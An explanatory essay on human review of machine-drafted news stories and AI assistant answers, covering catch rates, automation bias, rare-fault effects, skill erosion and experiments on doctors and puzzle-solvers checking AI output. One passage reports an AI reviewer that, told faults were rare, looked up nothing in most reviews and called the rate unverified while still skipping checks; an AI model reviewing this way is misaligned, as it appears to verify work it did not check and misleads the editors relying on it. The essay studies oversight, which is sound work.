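# Human review of AI-written news and AI assistants' answers

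## Who writes, who checks, and when

In human review of AI-written text, a person checks, corrects or expands what software has drafted. Newsrooms do this with stories and summaries, customer-service desks with replies, clinics with messages to patients, and some operators of AI assistants with the answers their users receive. The *reviewer* may be a reporter, an editor, a clinician, a support agent or a contractor. A system has a *human in the loop* if nothing it writes can take effect until a reviewer has approved, corrected or rejected it. People often use the phrase for looser setups too, where somebody reads the output the next day or could step in if they chose to, and this causes much of the confusion about what review achieves.

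The text comes from two different processes. In *template generation*, people write sentences with blanks, and software fills them with figures from a database according to fixed rules. The Associated Press has published company earnings stories of this kind since 2014. A *language-model draft* is text that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, composes from a prompt (a written instruction) and any source material someone supplies.

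### One set of results, written two ways

A hypothetical manufacturer publishes its quarterly results at seven in the morning. It reports revenue of $210 million and a profit of $1 million, compared with a loss of $2 million a year earlier. Further down, it mentions that the profit came from selling a warehouse and that its finance chief is leaving.

On the template route, a data supplier copies the figures into a database, the software works out the changes from last year, and a rule selects one sentence for a rise or another for a fall. The story can be published in seconds.

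Bad data enters when the supplier copies figures from a company's accounts. Companies commonly state their accounts in thousands of dollars, so a manufacturer's revenue of $210 million appears in the table as 210,000. If the supplier overlooks the note at the top, the story reports revenue of $210,000. A wrong rule is harder to spot. The usual formula for percentage change divides the difference by the old figure. If a company goes from a loss of 2 to a profit of 1, the formula gives (1 − (−2)) ÷ (−2) = −1.5, and the story reports that profit fell 150 percent. Whoever wrote the rule forgot about losses, and stories about every company that moves from loss to profit will contain the same error until someone fixes it.

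Even if the figures and the rules are both right, the text still leaves out the finance chief's departure, because the database has no field for departures. This is an *error of omission*, in which something is missing from the text but nothing on the page looks wrong. The template also puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because it always opens with profit, and this quarter's profit came from selling a warehouse. The software can't invent anything, though, because it can print only sentences that people wrote and figures that the database holds.

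On the other route, an editor gives the company's press release to a language model and asks for 200 words for general readers. Bad data can then come from the release itself, which may report an "adjusted" profit that leaves out awkward costs, or from a nine-month figure mistakenly used in place of the three-month one beside it. The prompt replaces the rule and can be written just as carelessly. If the editor asks the model to explain why profit rose and the release doesn't say, the model may make up a reason.

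That would be a *hallucination*, a statement that a language model invents with no support in its source material. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also covers fluent but false text, and gives fabricated quotes, incorrect statistics and misdated events as the typical cases in news. The change of method does not prevent omission or wrong emphasis. The draft may leave out the finance chief's exit even though it was in the material this time, in paragraph nine. If the company's press office opened with "record orders", the draft may well open with them too.

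The two methods also differ in how predictably their errors recur. An editor can run last year's figures through a template, find the 150 percent mistake, fix it once and expect the fix to hold. The same prompt to a language model can produce a clean draft one day and an invented quote the next, so one good draft is weak evidence that the next will be good.

### Where the reviewer can stand

The earliest human check comes before any story exists, when an editor approves the template. She reads its sentences, tests it with awkward figures such as losses and zeros, and signs off. Thousands of stories can then go out without anyone reading them. This check works very well for catching wrong rules in the template, but it can't catch a bad number that arrives next quarter. Strictly speaking, no human is in the loop, because the editor approves only the rules, not each story.

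The second place for review is between draft and publication. In a *draft-and-approve* workflow, every machine draft waits for a person's approval. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, set up a "rewrite desk" of this kind in January 2026. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the plan is for a specialist to use a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-check them. Business Report (2026) adds that an editor reviews the AI draft and sends it back to the reporter for a final look. That order makes sense because the reporter gathered the material and is the most likely person to notice what the draft left out. Reuters has a tool similar to the earnings example in daily use, called FactGenie, which pulls key facts from press releases for journalists to verify. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism,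 media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) lists it among current newsroom projects.

The word "approve" may not always mean a compulsory step. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that an editor *can* modify Business Insider's AI-drafted newsletters before they go out. Allowing an editor to change a draft is a weaker safeguard than requiring someone to approve it before publication.

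Two measures help in judging any such workflow. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects. If ten drafts in a hundred are faulty and the reviewer fixes seven, the catch rate is 70 percent and three faulty stories reach readers. The *editing burden* is the time and changes a draft needs before publication. At five minutes each, checking 4,000 earnings stories a quarter takes 333 hours. If checking and editing a draft takes longer than writing the story from scratch, the software saves no time. A heavy load also makes *automation bias* more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would give other sources. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that managers at the Indian news site Scroll have limited how much AI-assisted output staff must review, because the close reading was tiring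 them out.

A reporter can also start from the machine's draft and expand it. The software supplies the figures and an opening within seconds, and she then phones an analyst, asks about the warehouse and adds the finance chief to the story. This approach is the best for fixing omissions because it sends her outside the draft for new material. However, she may leave the software's text as it is while she works on the rest.

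Reviewing only flagged drafts takes much less reviewer time. Software holds back doubtful drafts, such as those with a profit change above 500 percent or a number that isn't in the press release, and publishes the rest. The overall catch rate is the share of faulty drafts the software flags multiplied by the share of those the reviewer corrects. If the software flags six of ten faulty drafts and the reviewer corrects 90 percent of the ones she sees, the catch rate is 54 percent. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 60 percent. Omissions are probably the errors missed most often, because a missing paragraph rarely triggers a flag.

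The remaining positions come after the public has seen the text. With *sampled review*, outputs go out unchecked and people examine only some of them, often afterwards. The rarer a fault is, the larger the sample needed to find it. If a fault occurs in one story out of 200, a random sample of 100 stories has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 500 has about a 92 percent chance. Sampling can also reveal patterns that reading drafts one at a time would miss. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, told the Reuters Institute that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a system favours male pronouns, but that it becomes visible across 10,000 texts. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish group JP/Politikens, argues in the same piece that newsrooms will increasingly need to examine their output as a whole as well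 as check each item.

The last kind of review is correction after complaints, which takes almost no work until someone complains. It catches only the errors that someone notices and wants fixed. The manufacturer's press office will call within minutes about "fell 150 percent", but it has no reason to call about the missing finance chief.

### The same positions for an assistant's answer

Suppose an investor asks an AI assistant on her phone whether a company made money last quarter and whether its dividend is safe.

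Staff could have approved a template beforehand that gives the latest profit figure and a link to the accounts. That reply would be accurate but would ignore the half of the question about the dividend. A person could instead approve each answer before it is sent, or look up the dividend policy and finish an answer the machine began. In 2015 Facebook launched M, an assistant with people behind it. The difficulty is that the investor is watching the screen during any delay, whereas a newspaper reader never knows that a story sat in a queue for five minutes.

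Flagging is an obvious choice for assistants. The software answers the profit question and passes the dividend question, which comes close to financial advice, to a human agent. Sampling is another option. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, runs a chatbot called Chat Migrante on curated official sources and its own journalism. Its staff evaluate the chatbot every fortnight and also negotiated regular automated tests with the vendor, according to the Reuters Institute. Review can also wait until a user complains, usually with a thumbs-down button.

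Late review helps less with an assistant's answers than with news. An editor who corrects a web page protects everyone who opens it afterwards. The wrong answer went only to the investor, who may have sold her shares by the time a rater reads the conversation, and a correction helps her only if the operator contacts her. Mistakes are also less likely to be reported. Thousands of people can spot one in a published story, including the company it concerns, but the investor is the only outsider who sees her answer, and she is unlikely to notice a mistake because she was asking about something she didn't know.

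### What the review is for

Organisations have at least three reasons to pay reviewers, and they tend to talk as if one person at one desk served them all.

The most obvious purpose of review is to improve the text. For this purpose, the reviewer can use any method that produces a correct story, including discarding the draft and starting again. She should spend her time where errors are likely or would have serious consequences.

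Review can also produce training data. Engineers can use corrections to improve the software if they have the draft, the corrected version and, preferably, the reason for the change. They also need ordinary cases, because flagged drafts alone give a skewed picture of the software's work. An editor who discards a draft and writes her own improves the story but gives the engineers little to use, because they can't tell which sentence bothered her. A rater who labels last week's answers helps the engineers, but too late to help the people who received those answers.

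The third aim is *editorial responsibility*, the duty of a named person or organisation to answer for what is published. It is a condition of an exemption from the labelling duty in the European Union's AI Act. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge others accept as legitimate) and responsibility (who can be held to account). The distinction is useful because an organisation can give these to different people. A contractor who must approve 300 answers an hour formally holds the decision right but has no time to learn anything about the answers. An editor-in-chief can be accountable for template stories that no human being has read, but that accountability has not made the stories any better.

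It follows that "we have human review" is close to uninformative until one knows which aim the review serves and where the reviewer stands.

### How common this is in newsrooms

Most journalists now use AI in some form, but far fewer use it to write. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a broadly representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists, conducted from August to November 2024. Some 56 percent used AI at work at least weekly, but only 10 percent used it at least monthly for first drafts of articles, and 16 percent for parts of articles such as headlines. The survey's definition of AI included rule-based automation, so these figures cover templates as well as language models. They are also two years old, and use has grown since. Medianet (2026), an Australian media-services company, reports that 54 percent of journalists personally use generative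 AI, up from 37 percent in 2024, mainly for summarising, transcription and research.

*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on whole newsrooms, from a survey of 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April. Staff use AI for transcription and translation in 78 percent of them, and for most other tasks in 21 to 40 percent. Drafting is among the slowest uses to spread. Software handles transcription entirely by itself in 10 percent of newsrooms, and each other task in 4 percent or less. The respondents were mostly editors and executives, recruited partly through LinkedIn, so newsrooms interested in AI are probably over-represented.

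The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* seems to point the other way, since drafting is among the uses that dominate its catalogue of 160 AI projects at 101 news organisations, launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The two findings are compatible because the catalogue covers projects that newsrooms made public, and a newsroom is more likely to announce a drafting tool than its use of AI to transcribe interviews. Policies also differ sharply between newspapers. According to TheWrap, The New York Times allows AI for tasks such as brainstorming search headlines but bars it from writing articles.

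Russell and colleagues measured AI use in published articles rather than relying on what people admit to in surveys. They ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, published from June to September 2025, through a detector called Pangram, which labelled 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. The team read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any AI use. The estimate depends on one detector, and some of the co-authors work for its maker, but a rival detector's results matched on 88 percent of a test set of 1,000 articles.

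None of these figures measures the share of machine drafts that a person reads before publication, which would matter most for review. The UK survey comes closest, with 44 percent of journalists saying that their main outlet has protocols or guidelines on human oversight, but it does not show how often those outlets check drafts.

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, across nine countries, an average of 24 percent of respondents said that in the past week they had seen a label marking content as made with AI, and 20 percent had seen a bullet-point AI news summary.

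## Why a human check catches some errors and misses others

Suppose that a person reads every draft, that a share e of the drafts is faulty and that the catch rate is c. The share published with a fault is then

e × (1 − c).

Yin, Su and Li (2026) base a theory of reviewers' pay on the same expression in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The expression is a simplification that ignores errors the reviewer adds while editing and counts a misspelt name the same as an invented quote.

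### How good the reviewer has to be

People make mistakes in stories they write by hand too. If a share h of those stories still has a fault after the usual editing, reviewed machine text is at least as accurate when e(1 − c) is no larger than h. Rearranged, that is

c ≥ 1 − h/e.

In a hypothetical newsroom where 10 percent of machine drafts and 2 percent of hand-written stories are faulty, the reviewer must catch 80 percent of the faulty drafts (1 − 2/10) to match the accuracy of hand-written stories. If she catches only a third, 6.7 percent of stories are published with a fault. If 4 percent of drafts were faulty, she would need to catch only half, and at 2 percent the desk could match its old accuracy without any review. Few desks know the fault rate of their hand-written stories, because hardly anyone audits them for comparison.

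The formula gives a rate, but the number of faulty stories also depends on how many are published. A desk that wrote 100 stories a week by hand published two faulty ones. With software it publishes 500, and about 33 of them are faulty if the reviewer catches a third of the faulty drafts. A reviewer who catches 80 percent still lets ten through.

### What the check costs in time

The time saved per story is the writing time saved, minus the checking time, minus the average time spent on fixes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a story takes 40 minutes to write by hand and 4 minutes to prompt, which saves 36 minutes. Careful checking takes 12 minutes and catches 80 percent of faults. If 10 drafts in 100 have a fault, 8 of them get fixed, at 15 minutes each. Fixes therefore average 1.2 minutes per story, and the desk saves 22.8 minutes per story overall.

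The easiest way to improve this figure is to check less. A reviewer who skims for 2 minutes and catches a third of the faults saves 33.5 minutes a story and looks like the better worker, but she also publishes nearly five more faulty stories in every hundred. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes dividing the minutes gained by the added share of faulty stories. The result, here 10.7 ÷ 0.047, or about 230 minutes, is the correction time per fault at which the saving disappears. Skimming saves time overall only if correcting a published error takes less than four hours, and the person who corrects it is often not the one who skimmed.

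The time it takes to check drafts also limits how much time a better model can save. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft. Even if every draft from GPT-5 (a 2025 model) were perfect, working with reviewed drafts would be at most 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. If the drafts were also instant, the limit would rise only to 3.7. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses the time experts took to grade drafts as a stand-in for review time.

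The average time an editor spends per story can also mislead when stories queue for the same editor. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this with standard queueing theory. In an invented example, stories arrive at random, one every 40 minutes on average. By hand, each takes exactly 30 minutes. With AI, each takes 10 minutes to check, but one in 20 comes back later and needs five hours of repair. The average time per story falls from 30 minutes to 25, but the average wait before the editor starts on a story rises from 45 minutes to 163, because one long repair delays every story behind it. In the paper's model, AI relieves an overloaded desk only if enough of the work goes through it and checking plus expected repairs takes less time than writing by hand.

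### Why the catch rate moves

c varies, most obviously with the time a reviewer spends, although it has been treated as fixed so far. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63 percent of faults in 5 minutes, 80 percent in 8 and 95 percent in 15, with fewer found in each extra minute than in the one before.

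Bartolucci and Vivo use a similar curve but add a floor, because reading alone will never reveal some faults. An editor who has only the draft can see that two percentages don't add up, but she can't tell an invented quote from a real one unless she also has the press release. Omissions are even harder to catch. To notice that the draft leaves out the finance chief's departure, she has to read the release and decide what matters in it, which is a good part of the work the software was supposed to save.

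The catch rate is an average over different kinds of error. If six of ten faulty drafts contain a wrong figure and the other four contain an omission, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong figures and 25 percent of the omissions has an overall catch rate of 64 percent. The desk could raise that rate by catching more wrong figures, without catching any more omissions.

Reviewers also miss errors because they use the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that writes software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible symptom, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Reading a news story for grammar and flow is a similarly generic check.

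Editors can often spot thin reporting in a person's copy by its vague or clumsy sentences. A language model writes an invented reason as smoothly as a real one, so checking only what looks wrong works badly. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) describes a television journalist who learned this when errors got into an election quiz she made with AI.

Automation bias can also lower the catch rate, even when the reviewer has the time and the source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from research on older automation: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that psychologists call these errors of omission and commission, with "omission" meaning a lapse by the person, not a gap in the text. The safety report also finds evidence of the bias with newer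 AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) found journalists, including professionals, filming videos from AI-written scripts without correcting phrases the software had plainly made up.

Workload makes this worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, found that people neglect an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable or when they are at the end of a shift. Some of the neglect is rational. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue should let more low-risk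 drafts through unread, because each minute she spends on one delays all the others. Drafts therefore get less scrutiny on busy news days, when there are more of them and more is at stake.

### Rare faults

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the founding experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 percent to 30 percent.

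Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People's ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change, but they wanted more evidence before saying a target was there. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although the smaller studies reported the most extreme results, so the true average may well be lower. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. News reviewers rarely get such feedback, which is another reason to expect a weaker effect among them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and point to lapses in attention instead.

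It would be surprising if an editor were immune to this effect, even though none of the people in these experiments were checking prose and an editor, unlike a baggage screener, has to understand what she reads. A fault rate of a few percent is well within the range the experiments covered. Research on automation suggests the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

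Paying for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If a contractor earns a bonus for every correct answer and one draft in ten is faulty, careful checking can change the outcome of at most one task in ten. If only one draft in a hundred is faulty, the bonus has to be ten times as large to motivate the same care. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as faults become rarer. Their proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, which fits a piece-rate contractor better than a reporter whose byline is on the story.

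Their remedy is to plant faults and pay reviewers for finding them. The incentive then depends on how often the manager plants a fault, not on how often the software makes one. Research on visual search offers some support for this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. On a news desk, a false alarm means an editor spending time on a correct sentence or changing it to a wrong one. The desk would also need a reliable way to remove any planted fault the reviewer missed.

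### Do better models make review useless?

Improving the software can reduce the share of items published with a fault even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults that remain. Suppose the share of items with a fault (e) falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the share of those faults that reviewers catch (c) drops from 80 percent to 40 percent. The share published with a fault still falls, from 2 percent to 0.6 percent. Even if the reviewers stopped reading, it would be only 1 percent.

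She does, however, catch far fewer faults per hour in the second case. In the first, she spends 83 hours reading 1,000 drafts at 5 minutes each and catches 80 faults, about one an hour. In the second, she catches four in the same time, about one every 21 hours. That is obviously worth the time if the faults are wrong drug doses, but not if they are clumsy headlines.

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall without any lapse on her part, because checking is less worthwhile when faults are rarer. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true fault rate and expects to lose ten hours for each missed fault checks for about 12 minutes when 10 percent of drafts are faulty and about 4 minutes when 2 percent are. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts are still faulty after her check. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce faults in the published text until its fault rate drops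 below 0.85 percent, when checking is no longer worth her time.

Human review works badly when the reviewer trusts the software more than she should. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty and the same reviewer believes that 1 percent are, she checks for less than a minute and lets through faults in 8.5 percent of all drafts. Better software can even increase published faults if it makes reviewers less careful. If the share of faulty drafts falls from 10 percent to 5 but a reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 percent to 50, the share of drafts published with faults rises from 2 percent to 2.5. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model in which workers divide limited time between care and quantity. Workers who judge the AI correctly get more done as it improves. Those who overrate it can get less done with a larger AI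 model over part of the range, while those who underrate it gain more slowly. Both results are theoretical, and experiments are needed to show how often this happens at real news desks.

A desk that wants to stop checking drafts needs to know its fault rate, which it can learn only by checking. If k audited drafts contain no faults, the true rate is below roughly 3/k with 95 percent confidence. In Lijo's test, the AI model Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 short briefs on companies' accounts without an error, which puts the rate below about 2.1 percent for that kind of brief but is little evidence about any other kind.

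### A second check

A second reviewer can catch faults that the first one misses. If the two work independently, with catch rates c₁ and c₂, the share of items published with a fault is e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), where e is the share of drafts with a fault. If e is 10 percent and each reviewer catches 60 percent of faults, 1.6 percent of items are published with a fault, compared with 4 percent with one reviewer.

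Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose six in ten faulty drafts have a wrong figure and the rest have only omissions. If both reviewers catch every wrong figure and miss every omission, each still has a catch rate of 60 percent, but the second adds nothing and 4 percent of all drafts go out faulty. A less extreme overlap is probably more typical. If half the faults are easy (caught 90 percent of the time) and half are hard (caught 30 percent of the time), two reviewers who never speak to each other let out 2.5 percent, over half as much again as the formula predicts. The second reviewer also has a harder job than the first, because her drafts contain fewer faults and the first reviewer has already missed the ones that remain. In visual search, Wolfe and colleagues tried having two people work on the task together, and it was one of the remedies that failed.

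A second AI can be a good check or a nearly worthless one, depending on the fault rate given in its instructions. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted wrong figure. The model could look up each figure in the companies' filings. When its instructions gave the true fault rate, no wrong figure got through. When they put the rate at 3 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 percent of the briefs. Adding a warning to treat the 3 percent as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

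The reviewer in that test missed wrong figures only when it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. A note on a draft that says "already fact-checked" could plausibly lead a person or software to skip such checks too. The test used one model and covered only planted numerical errors, not omissions.

A second AI is much less useful without the source. It can check only whether the draft is plausible, and if its training data overlaps with that of the model that wrote the draft, it may well rate the same falsehoods as plausible. A colleague who pastes the text into the same chatbot adds little more, and the newsroom may not know this has happened. One Norwegian journalist told Reisjå and Løvlie that he couldn't say whether the colleagues who checked his work had used AI to do it.

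A second check works better if the reviewer reads the press release before opening the draft and lists the five facts a reader most needs. If the finance chief is on her list but not in the story, she has found the omission that two careful readings of the draft would have missed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

All this assumes the reviewer is skilled. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the skills of the people who oversee it. She was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and people monitored them and stepped in when something went wrong.

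Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever he can, leaving the operator the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Stepping in takes skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. He also has to step in when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

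Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log didn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it impossible for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than they did. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training people.

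Much of this also applies to an editor who used to write earnings stories and now approves them. She knows to check whether a one-off sale explains a jump in profit because she once got it wrong herself. Her successor, who has only approved drafts, may not know to check for this.

Bainbridge's "impossible task" applies less well to editors. Her operator had to judge the computer's decisions as they happened. An editor can hold a story for ten minutes, and comparing a figure with a company's accounts is far easier than writing the story. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. People reviewing breaking news or live customer chats have less time, so their work is closer to the operator's.

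Later writers have mostly extended her argument. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the ironies in three fields that depend heavily on technology. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to her own discipline. Engineers use training, procedures and automation to suppress variation in how people work, but few of those measures would succeed without that variation. An example is a reporter who ignores the checklist and phones the company.

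*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of tasks on which people must stay engaged to keep their skill. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where φ is the skill they gain by working through one of the AI's failures, γ is the skill they lose on each task they leave to it, and π is the AI's failure rate. The share rises as the AI fails less often. If one failure teaches 20 times as much as one unattended task erodes, people must engage with a third of the tasks at a failure rate of 10 percent and with 83 percent of them at a failure rate of 1 percent.

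Checking a correct draft is practice too, which could weaken the argument. *The Institutional Window* shows that the required share still rises as failures become rarer, unless people learn exactly as much from a correct draft as from a failure, but the rise can be small. If they learn half as much from a correct draft, the required share in the invented example is about 8 percent at the higher failure rate and 9 percent at the lower, a difference no news desk would notice. The argument therefore depends on how much people learn from careful checking, and they presumably learn almost nothing from skimming.

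Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, training them on simulators. Newsrooms can similarly have editors write some stories from scratch. If editors write one story in ten this way, the desk loses a tenth of the time AI saves, but auditing those stories also lets it measure its own h.

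## Experiments on people checking AI drafts

Researchers give people drafts with faults the researchers planted or already knew about, then count how many remain at the end. They need to know where the faults are to measure the share people catch. On a working news desk, a fault that everyone misses goes uncounted, so the desk looks better than it is.

### Doctors answering patients

Biro and colleagues tested doctors in this way in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington took part in a simulation. Every doctor received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were faulty.

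Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults in the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

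At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each fault, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. The average doctor missed two thirds of them, a catch rate (c) of about a third. Before review, 22 percent of the drafts were faulty (e), so about 15 percent were still faulty afterwards, or e(1 − c).

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65 percent missed each fault, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message and left the fault in. A doctor might, for example, add a friendlier greeting but leave the parent wrongly believing that the child has a stomach bug. Edits are therefore weak evidence of careful review, though some clinics and newsrooms may count them as such.

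Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent called them safe to use. But only one doctor caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a faulty one. Asking reviewers whether review works is therefore no substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

The doctors overlooked the misspelt medicine about as often as the missed diagnoses, even though the misspelling was visible on the page and they could spot the missed diagnoses only by thinking about the patient's message. This is weak evidence, because with so few doctors, 13 misses out of 20 fits a true miss rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent.

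The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation than the sample size. Every doctor had a draft for every message, and a busy doctor who wrote her own reply might have missed the ketoacidosis too. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers let dangerous faults through, but not how many they missed because of the draft. The results fit all of the explanations the researchers suggest: automation bias, fatigue, a tendency to assume that the draft agrees with one's own view, and difficulty thinking of other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen.

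It's hard to say whether the catch rate would be higher or lower in a real clinic. Doctors may well take more care when a real child is ill. But faults are probably rarer in real work than four in 18, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. The researchers suspected that the run of good drafts had dulled the doctors' attention. So the one-third figure is a warning about what qualified people can miss, but a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

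### With and without the machine's answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a working paper from the Wharton School, provides the comparison that the doctors' study lacks. It reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

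In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to use a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could then enter any answer.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The puzzles were a fairly easy test of checking, because participants could tell that an answer was wrong from the question alone, without a press release or medical training.

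The table shows how often people answered correctly. The AI columns include puzzles where participants had the chatbot available but didn't open it.

| Correct answers, percent | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised people's average accuracy from about 46 percent to 51 percent. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on 64 percent of the puzzles before they did better without it. The chatbot helped only because people did so badly alone. An editor whose hand-written stories are 98 percent free of faults could gain far less from a machine's help and lose much more by adopting its mistakes.

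Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. Like the doctors, participants had little idea how well they were checking.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 percent to 33. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 20 percent to 12 on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Part of the decline came from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. People with the limit adopted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without it (72 percent against 75), but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. A reviewer on deadline could have the same trouble, since she has to correct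 errors as well as notice them.

### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They still adopted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

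I think this is a real but limited success. As the table shows, the bonus group also did much better on puzzles without AI, so much of the improvement came from trying harder in general. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the bonus group did 19 percentage points worse than it did alone, and the other group did 12 points worse. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that bad advice harms motivated people less.

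Shaw and Nave gave the same people both money for accuracy and feedback, so they can't tell which one helped. Employers would want to know, because they can pay for accuracy but can rarely tell an editor within seconds whether she was right. A news desk could give feedback that quickly on errors it had planted in the drafts itself.

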